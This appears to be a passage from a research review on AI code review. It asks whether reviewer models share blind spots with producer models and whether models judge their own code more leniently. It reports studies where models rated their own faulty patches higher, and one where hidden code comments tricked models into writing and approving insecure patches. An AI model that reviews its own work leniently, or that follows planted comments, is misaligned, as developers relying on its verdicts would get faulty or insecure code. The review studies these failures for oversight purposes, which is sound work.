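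In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficult inputs, so a covariance replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

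The same is possible in review. A reviewer that misses 18% of the defects in easy tasks and 8% in hard ones also has an average miss rate of 17%. Paired with the producer in the example, it would let through a defect in 1.25% of tasks, which is less than 1.7%.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), contains the version of the model closest to code review. They use the calculation above with faults in place of tasks. For each possible fault, they multiply the probability that a program contains it by the probability that a check misses it. They applied the model to an experiment on two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, in which 27 students read the code to find faults and 36 others tested it.

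On one program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, one reader and one tester would together miss 21.7%. The miss rates for the individual faults imply a lower figure, 17.9%, because readers and testers had trouble with different faults. For example, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while readers missed it 15% of the time. On the other program, the covariance between their miss rates was slightly positive, so the combined miss rate was 19.9% instead of the predicted 19.4%. Even there, a reader and a tester would together miss fewer faults than two readers, who would miss 23.5%.

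The experiment shows that the covariance can be negative, but sixteen faults are too few to show how often it is. For two language models, a negative covariance would require the reviewer to do best where the producer does worst. That seems unlikely for models that learned from similar text, unless the reviewer works in a very different way.

### One program, written by students and by agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully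 checked reference program.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. It used five coding tools, 23 models (including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
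|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |

*Results over one million inputs, from Knight and Leveson and Ron and colleagues. The 702 and the 126 follow from the published failure counts.*

All but four of the students' 27 programs gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. The two universities' teaching doesn't explain this, because every shared fault the researchers examined appeared in programs from both.

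Some of these shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program used. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They don't think the specification was ambiguous, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its flaws.

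The agents' most common mistake was also about geometry. It mainly affected two of the 15 launch conditions, both of which check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program can reject points that do fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools.

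This one mistake explains nearly all the overlap. In each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a trio that includes at least two of those 18 programs fails on all 419 inputs, and such trios account for almost all of the remaining failures.

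Ron and colleagues' analysis gives little support for their claim that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. The circle mistake is an error on any reasonable reading of the specification. Ron and colleagues did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where it was unclear which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a threshold. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different angle from the one in the reference program, and because of rounding they got different answers in borderline cases.

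### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

A study from July 2026 covers more problems but weaker models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, solve 224 competition problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On an average problem, 65.9% of the pairs of faulty programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict.

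A majority vote among three programs written by different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which is 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all three programs, the vote achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Different models therefore failed more independently than one model used repeatedly, but their failures were still far from independent. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

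Programs that fail different tests can still share a mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, but most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Counting shared test failures may therefore understate how often models reason wrongly in the same way.

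*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. The study was not about programming. Two models that are usually right will agree most of the time for that reason alone, so the researchers looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

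On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Comparing these figures with random choice overstates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people answering independently would probably also agree on more than a third of their shared mistakes on questions with three wrong options.

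Models by the same developer had more similar errors, but the size of the effect differed between the two leaderboards. On the first, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

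Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and others, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper's similarity measure has three features. It adjusts for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas a simpler measure would record only that both models were wrong. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a model that narrowly prefers an answer from one that is nearly certain of it.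 Kim and colleagues' own measure has the first two features but not the third.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had less similar failures. The failures of GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least, and those of pairs of weak models overlapped most. One likely reason is that the weak models shared simple faults that the strong ones avoided, such as using an algorithm that was too slow for large inputs. The studies also measured different things, since two models can fail the same test without giving the same wrong answer. None included the best current models, so it is unclear whether a better reviewer will share more or fewer blind spots with a better producer.

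### Do judges err in the same places?

Kim and colleagues also simulated using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Every such judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions that it had got wrong itself. Several judges gave especially inflated scores to other models by the same developer. A reviewer that works out its own solution and compares it with the code could make the same mistakes.

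*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a study that began in September 2026, compared two kinds of model as judges of actual work. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted answer, while the language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) can reason before they answer. All of them judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, with texts such as chemistry answers, students' essays and chatbot replies.

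When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Because the judges shared so many errors, sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

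The 96.0% probably overstates how much the judges' errors overlap in general. A judge tends to be confident when an answer looks obvious, and other judges are likely to find it obvious too. Some of the judgments counted as errors may not be wrong. On six of the seven datasets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the human raters may have followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention. In that case, the judges shared a stricter standard but didn't necessarily misjudge the work.

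### Separating the causes

Two models can appear to miss the same defects for several reasons, and an overlap figure alone is not enough to determine which ones apply.

Hard tasks are enough to cause shared misses, even without shared training, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Nogueira and colleagues' check for independence assumes that all tests in a group are equally hard, so some of the overlap they found must come from tests that were harder than the rest. They analysed boundary cases separately to reduce this effect, but difficulty can also vary within each group.

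If **shared training** is the cause, related models should be more similar than their accuracy alone would predict. Kim's results for models with the same developer or architecture fit this explanation, as does the weaker effect of voting among copies of one model. However, nearly all models learn from much of the same public text, and comparing models from different developers can't reveal the effects of what they all have in common. The circle mistake could come from flawed code in many models' training data, or it could just be easy to make.

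**An ambiguous requirement** can cause an overlap that the simple formula leaves out. The formula assumes that on tasks of the same difficulty, the producer's error has no bearing on whether the reviewer misses it. Without that assumption, it needs a third term:

escape rate = E[w] × E[m] + Cov(w, m) + E[c]

Here c is the covariance that remains between the producer's errors and the reviewer's misses at a given difficulty. Suppose half of all models misread "inactive" as "has not signed in", and a reviewer with this reading approves any code based on it. If the producer and the reviewer interpret the word independently, a quarter of attempts end with an approved defect. If the reviewer always reads the word as the producer does, the share rises to half, even though the word is no more ambiguous. Rewriting the requirement to remove the ambiguity and repeating the experiment would show how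 much of an overlap the ambiguity causes, because the errors due to it should disappear.

**Faulty labels** can make models appear to share errors when they all gave the right answer. They can also make better models appear to make more similar mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions, and every model answers those 30 correctly. Two strong models are both wrong on 30 other questions and choose the same wrong answer on 10 of them, as expected by chance with three wrong options. They appear to share 60 errors and to agree on 40 of them, or 67%. Two weak models are both wrong on 210 other questions and agree on 70, so they appear to share 240 errors and to agree on 100 of them, or 42%. The strong models' errors look more alike, although both pairs agree on their real errors only as often as expected by chance.

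Kim and colleagues treat the answer key as correct, so some of the effect of accuracy in their results may come from wrong labels. The same problem affects code review. If a test checks for something that isn't in the requirement, as many tests in Shen's experiment may have done, a producer that writes correct code appears to have made an error that the reviewer missed, even though the reviewer was right to approve the code.

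### Writing code is not the same as reviewing it

The two N-version studies of language models show where models go wrong when both models write code, which is only indirect evidence about review. A reviewer may recognise a mistake it would have made itself, because checking a line is often easier than coming up with it. It may also miss a mistake it would never have made, because the producer's comments make the faulty code look deliberate, as seems to have happened with the Selenium change in Yang's benchmark.

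Rao and Callison-Burch studied judging, but not of code, and they compared judges only with each other. If two reviewers miss the same defects, the second adds less than a team would expect. But the team also needs to know whether its producer tends to introduce those defects. Two reviewers that both routinely miss a certain security flaw do little harm if the producer almost never introduces it. Kim's multiple-choice questions are even further from review, since the models neither wrote nor examined an artifact.

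To measure the overlap directly, researchers would have one model, the producer, write solutions to many tasks, use reliable tests to identify the wrong ones, and give those to the reviewer. This yields the escape rate and the share of the producer's errors that the reviewer misses, but not why it misses them. The reviewer would also have to examine other producers' wrong solutions to the same tasks. Comparing miss rates task by task keeps task difficulty constant. If the reviewer still missed more of one producer's errors, that would suggest a shared blind spot, provided the errors were equally easy to see. When the producer and the reviewer are the same model, the comparison also tests whether a model is more lenient towards its own code.

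## Does a model judge its own code more leniently?

A model can approve its own faulty code without being lenient. Suppose it reviews a function it wrote that deletes accounts based on the time since the last sign-in. The model may not know that people stay signed in for years, in which case it would approve the same function from anyone. It may prefer code that resembles what it usually writes. Or it may trust the function because the conversation presents it as the model's own work. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

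| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know it is a defect | Who wrote the code | The defect | It misses the defect in everyone's code, even when asked to look for it |
| The model prefers familiar-looking code | The style of the code | Whether the code is correct | It favours its own code more than other judges do, until the style is removed |
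| The model trusts what appears to be its own work | Where the code appears in the conversation | The code, word for word | It rates the code higher in its own message than in the user's |

### Two models in every role

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether that program was correct.

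| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

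*From Xiang and colleagues; the numbers of faulty and correct drafts follow from the pass rates.*

A review helps only if it fixes more drafts than it breaks. Claude fixed 26 of GPT's drafts and broke 5, a net gain of 21. GPT fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13, a net loss of 10. In one of those 13, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 3, for no net change.

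Programs were correct about 90% of the time after Claude reviewed them and about 84% of the time after GPT did, almost regardless of which model had written the draft. The reviewer's ability explains these results at least as well as shared blind spots do. If shared blind spots were the main problem, a different model should review a draft better than the model that wrote it, which was true for GPT's drafts but not for Claude's. The reviewer's ability may matter because a reviewer that has to return a whole program partly solves the problem again.

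The same numbers allow a rough test of leniency. Of the 232 final programs, 204 were correct when the models reviewed their own drafts, compared with 200 when they reviewed each other's. Self-review therefore did not visibly reduce correctness here, although a difference of four programs is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Each model broke the other's correct drafts about twice as often as its own, 12% against 7% for GPT and 6% against 3% for Claude. This is consistent with leniency, since a model that judges its own code leniently would change less of it. But Claude's correct drafts include solutions to problems that GPT had failed to solve, so GPT may have broken more of them because it is worse at those problems. Claude's two percentages are based on only eight broken drafts in total.

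GPT's self-review also shows that most of its errors were not fixed gaps in its knowledge, because it repaired 21 of its 33 faulty drafts without running them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done more checking while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem and GPT took 39. (Not every fix involved much insight. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading GPT's solution.)

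Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT's code and leaving Claude's code unreviewed. For these problems, though, it would have been better to use Claude alone, which was correct slightly more often than GPT with Claude's review and cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. The study covers one pair of models and self-contained programs, so the ranking may not hold for changes to a large repository. The reviewer always had to return a program, so the study also doesn't show how often either model would have approved faulty code if asked for a verdict.

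### Errors that a model can recognise

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested more directly whether models can identify errors in their own code. They asked models to write security-sensitive code and analysed it with Z3, a program that can prove a vulnerability by finding an input that triggers it. A typical case was a C function that reserves memory for n numbers without checking whether the size calculation overflows. If n is large enough, the function reserves far too little memory.

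They then gave 89 pieces of code with proven vulnerabilities back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (79%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. All five models are now old.

So a model can make an error that it can also recognise. Asking for secure code at the outset helped much less, lowering the share of programs that the analysis flagged as vulnerable only from 64.8% to 60.8% on the 50 prompts used for this test. Having the same model review its code can therefore be worthwhile, because it may not use all of its knowledge while writing.

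The test included no clean code, so it could not measure the false alarm rate, and Mistral Large's perfect score may partly reflect a tendency to label all code vulnerable. The prompt also specified what kind of problem to look for. A model asked only whether a pull request is ready to merge might well find fewer vulnerabilities. Labeling code as vulnerable is also easier than naming the proven flaw.

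The 19 misses aren't evidence of leniency either, because no other model reviewed the same code. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind the analysis tool, contrast the 79% detection rate with the 55.8% of programs that were vulnerable in their main test. The gap between these numbers has no clear meaning, because a detection rate and a defect rate measure different things.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V3. As problems got harder, the model became less accurate at judging people's solutions, but on the hardest problems it became more accurate at judging its own. The researchers conclude that it can still recognise its own mistakes. But the model may simply be rejecting nearly everything, which would make it right most of the time if most of its solutions to the hardest problems are wrong.

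### Does a model prefer its own code?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others. Much of the interest in it began with Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own news summaries over those by other models and by people. When they trained models to recognise their own summaries better or worse, self-preference rose and fell with recognition.

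A model may prefer its own code because that code is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. If one model's programs are correct 90% of the time and another's 60%, a fair judge will usually pick the first model's programs, even if the judge is that model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

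For code, tests can settle which answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a model picks its own wrong answer, occurred mainly on tasks the model was bad at.

Even that may not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at judging solutions to it, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Both times, the judge had to choose between the wrong answer and a better one. The measure is

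self-preference = P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks another model's wrong answer)

On a set of short Python tasks, 11 judges picked their own wrong program 33% of the time on average. Subtracting how often they picked other models' wrong programs left only about 4 percentage points. This remainder ranged from roughly zero to 10 points and was statistically significant for seven of the 11. Across all the tasks in the study, including mathematics, translation and summaries, the subtraction left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference.

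These judges were all old models, such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Ignorance could also explain some of the remaining 4 points, because a model may judge its own wrong program with the same misunderstanding that made it wrong. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with only wrong answers that matched the judge's own. The results were similar but less precise.

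### Style instead of authorship

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) looked at what might cause the remaining preference in code. They showed a model two Python solutions to the same task, one its own, and asked which was better without saying who wrote each one. A third model judged the same pairs to show how attractive each solution was to an outsider.

In the one clear case of self-preference, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's solution 63% of the time. The gap was just as large when both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so correctness didn't explain it.

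Claude's solutions almost always included a docstring, a short description at the start of a function. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude usually chose that one, and did much the same when judging two other models' code. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names, Claude's preference for its own code disappeared (it was now one point below Gemini's).

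The models also barely recognised their own code. When shown a single solution and asked whether they had written it, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, adjusted so that guessing scores 50%. When asked to pick their own solution from a pair, they tended to pick the longer or better documented one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both identified GPT-5's code as their own about 70% of the time.

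A preference for good documentation is reasonable if the documentation is correct, but a misleading comment can hide a defect, as in the Selenium example. A different model could make the same mistake. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. But across all the descriptions, a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected from the models' general preferences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

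The evidence on whether current models behave the same way is mixed and comes from outside code review. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, propose ideas for improving machine learning systems and predict how well each idea would work. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas of the same quality (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

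*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports strong self-preference in answers to medical questions. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.2 places on average and 2.9 places for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depends on the measure, though. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, but it had the most negative bias of the eight when bias was measured by scores instead of ranks.

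Comparing judges on the same answer controls for its quality, but not for honest disagreement about what makes an answer good. A model that values warnings about side effects or checks on every input will include them in its own answers and reward them in others'. This can look like self-preference even if the model would reward anyone who shared its standards. The machine learning study avoids this problem because its experiments had known results.

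### When the code appears as the model's own message

In all of these comparisons, the judge could at most infer who had written the work. With coding agents, authorship is often much more obvious. A developer may ask an agent to fix a bug and then, in the same conversation, ask whether the fix is correct. The model also receives the earlier messages, where the fix is marked as its own.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how this affects the model's judgment. They had models write patches for real issues in open-source projects and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The three conditions placed the patch in the user's message in a new conversation, in the model's own previous message, or in the same reply as the rating.

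The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Where GPT-5's patch appeared | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 | not given |
| In the judge's previous message | 0.92 | 0.99 |
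| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

*From Khullar and colleagues; for Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers inserted GPT-5's patch as if Claude had written it.*

When GPT-5 judged its own patches in a new conversation, it rated a faulty patch above a correct one about 1% of the time, compared with 8% to 11% in the conversation where it had written them. The error rate rose mainly because GPT-5 gave faulty patches higher ratings. It recognised nearly all of the same faults when the patches were in a user's message, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

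(The 0.99 doesn't mean that GPT-5 would be a nearly perfect gate. The faulty patches here had failed the project's ordinary tests, while those in Shen's experiment had passed them and were presumably much harder to recognise.)

Khullar and colleagues also hid comments in the code to trick models into writing insecure patches, and asked the models whether to approve the patches. In one set-up, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason more made no consistent difference.

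The code's position in the conversation explains only part of the bias. Placing GPT-5's patches in Claude's previous message did not make Claude worse at judging them, and across ten models the bias was strongest when the judge had written the code itself. Most models judged an essay by another author more harshly when the conversation presented it as the model's own. A test that uses prepared examples instead of the agent's own work can therefore make a self-checking agent look more reliable than it is.

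It is unclear how this fits with Barkhordar and Thapa's finding that models barely recognise their own code. Perhaps a model can respond to code that resembles what it would have written without being able to say who wrote it. The two studies also differ in code length and in whether earlier messages were present, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Does telling the model who wrote it matter?

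Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. When the patch was in a user's message, saying that the model itself or another model had written it typically changed the rating by no more than half a point out of 10.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to disagree. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose sets of ingredients for a story and then rate the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, eight of the judges showed no overall self-preference once Chae and colleagues controlled for the sets' quality and the judges' strictness. They left out the other two because they gave almost everything the same few scores.

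Labeling a set "your own selection" rather than a selection by "another language model" raised its rating by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. In a second experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall rating by 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the rating for feasibility.

The two studies' results are more similar than their descriptions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of wording weak because the model's own earlier message had a much larger effect. Judging a story is also more subjective than judging the security of a patch, so a label probably affects it more.

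### How much leniency is left?

When a model reviews its own code in a new conversation, with no label identifying the author, there is little evidence of leniency once researchers control for quality. On short Python programs, the leniency of older models was about 4 percentage points, and the one clear preference that Barkhordar and Thapa found disappeared once the code had no docstrings or comments. The medical results are a reason not to assume that current models are free of this bias. Leniency can be much greater in the conversation where the model wrote the code, at least for GPT-5 and other models from 2025.

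If the reviewer already starts in a new conversation, a team would therefore gain little by switching models only to avoid favouritism. It can gain much more by switching to a more capable model, as Claude's reviews of GPT's drafts show. But even without favouritism, a self-review will miss a mistake if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

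## What makes a second check more independent?

A second check helps most when it tends to catch the defects the producer tends to introduce. A team can try to achieve this in five ways, each addressing a different cause of shared errors.

| Change | Shared error it can remove | Shared error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh session | The model trusts code because the conversation presents it as its own | Anything the model doesn't know or misreads |
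| A different model | Gaps in one model's knowledge | Gaps that both models have, and wording that both misread |
| A separate specification | The reviewer guesses the purpose of the code from the code | Mistakes and omissions in the specification |
| Running the code | The reviewer misjudges what the code does | Wrong expected results, and inputs that nobody tries |
| A person | Models lack knowledge that nobody wrote down | Wording that people misread too, and defects that people overlook |

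### A fresh session

Starting a fresh session takes almost no effort, and it can stop a model from trusting its own earlier messages, a tendency that made GPT-5 worse at judging its own patches. But a fresh session doesn't add knowledge, so a model that misread "inactive" the first time will probably misread it again.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared fresh sessions with other kinds of review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, 150 in all. Song tested ten ways of reviewing the artifacts and ran each one three times on every artifact, for 900 sessions.

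Claude scored 27.1% on F1 when it reviewed an artifact in the same conversation where it had written it, and 28.6% when it reviewed only the artifact in a fresh session. The difference was not statistically significant. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of findings that match a planted error. When Claude reviewed the artifact a second time in the original conversation, its score fell to 21.7%, significantly worse than in a fresh session.

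Song measured lists of errors, while the GPT-5 result was about ratings of whole patches. A fresh session may therefore matter more for a verdict than for a list of findings.

### A different model

Song also used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as outside reviewers. The table compares reviews by Claude in fresh sessions with reviews by GPT-5.4, all with the same prompt.

| Reviews of each artifact | Planted errors found |
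|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by each, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

*From Song. The last two rows leave out one artifact because a review session failed.*

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). This may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because the two models differ, since a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together. The mixed pair found only 4.1 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews (−2.1 to 10.3), which could be chance.

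The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using a more capable one. If only capability mattered, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do at least as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair beat both same-model pairs, as expected if difference also mattered, but its lead over the GPT-5.4 pair was too small to settle the question.

A weak outside model did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 24.0% when it was also given the original request and 27.0% when it wasn't, no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Its findings overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, but this is partly because it found fewer errors, so low overlap is a poor reason to choose a reviewer.

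Claude and GPT-5.4 also had 65 misses in common, compared with about 54 expected from their separate detection rates if their misses were independent. This fits the covariance result, since some errors are harder for every reviewer. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by at least one reviewer only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The ranking was different for code alone. With the same prompt, Claude scored 40.7% on code it had written and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% on that code, while GPT-5.4 was well ahead on the tutorials. This is weak evidence because there were only ten artifacts of each kind, but it is a reason not to apply the overall result directly to code review.

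### Doubts about the data

Song audited the 900 records and found that the Claude reviews have no raw output, only files into which another Claude session had copied the findings. In one run of reviews in the original conversation, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and 14 failed sessions by other models. Excluding the run reduced the advantage of a fresh session over the original conversation from 4.1 points to 1.5.

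The automatic scoring was also rough. It gave credit for any finding on the same line as a planted error, even if the finding described another problem. It also compared the words of each finding with an answer key in Korean, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The language mismatch may have lowered Claude's score and inflated the measured benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

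A more basic limit is that Claude planted the errors on purpose, so it presumably knew they were wrong. A blind spot is an error that a model doesn't recognise. The experiment can therefore show how well reviewers find errors in Claude's work, but it provides little evidence about whether they share Claude's blind spots.

Song also reanalysed an older public dataset of mistakes in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. A mixed pair of reviews found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two same-model reviews did (−1.2 to 2.2). This doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't refute it either, because the reviewers were models from early 2024.

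### Two runs of one model also differ

Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors using the same specified prompt. The Claude pair in the table combined its best run with a much weaker one, which found only 8 errors that the best run had missed. Part of GPT-5.4's apparent contribution may therefore be due to Claude's bad luck in the second run. Luck can't explain all of it, because even the worst mixed pair of runs found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best Claude pair.

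Repeat runs also provide the right baseline for overlap between models. Of the errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, both found 46.1% on average. Two runs of Claude shared 52.2%, and two runs of GPT-5.4 shared 59.3%, so most of the disagreement between Claude and GPT-5.4 would have occurred without changing the model.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes how this kind of variation can produce a false result. Kwon built a review system with Codex and Gemini models and ran it three times on each of eight files with a planted defect. The system named the defect in 14 of 24 runs with one pass and in 22 of 24 with two. A standard test that treats the 24 runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, which most researchers would call significant.

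But three runs on the same file are not three independent observations. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up that Kwon tested, the system either found the defect all three times or missed it all three times. Kwon therefore grouped the runs by file. Two passes did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If chance alone decided the five, they would all favour the same set-up with probability

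2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The p-value for a second result, a lead of 18 to 9 over an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

Three of the set-ups used identical prompts in their first pass, yet they named the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of the 24 runs. So of the lead of eight (22 against 14), six came from a better first pass and only two from the second. (Kwon didn't confirm that the model versions and settings were identical.)

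The second pass may still be useful, since eight files are enough to reliably detect only a very large effect. More runs on the same eight files would not help. Kwon estimates that a new experiment would need 12 to 25 files to detect a smaller effect.

### A separate specification

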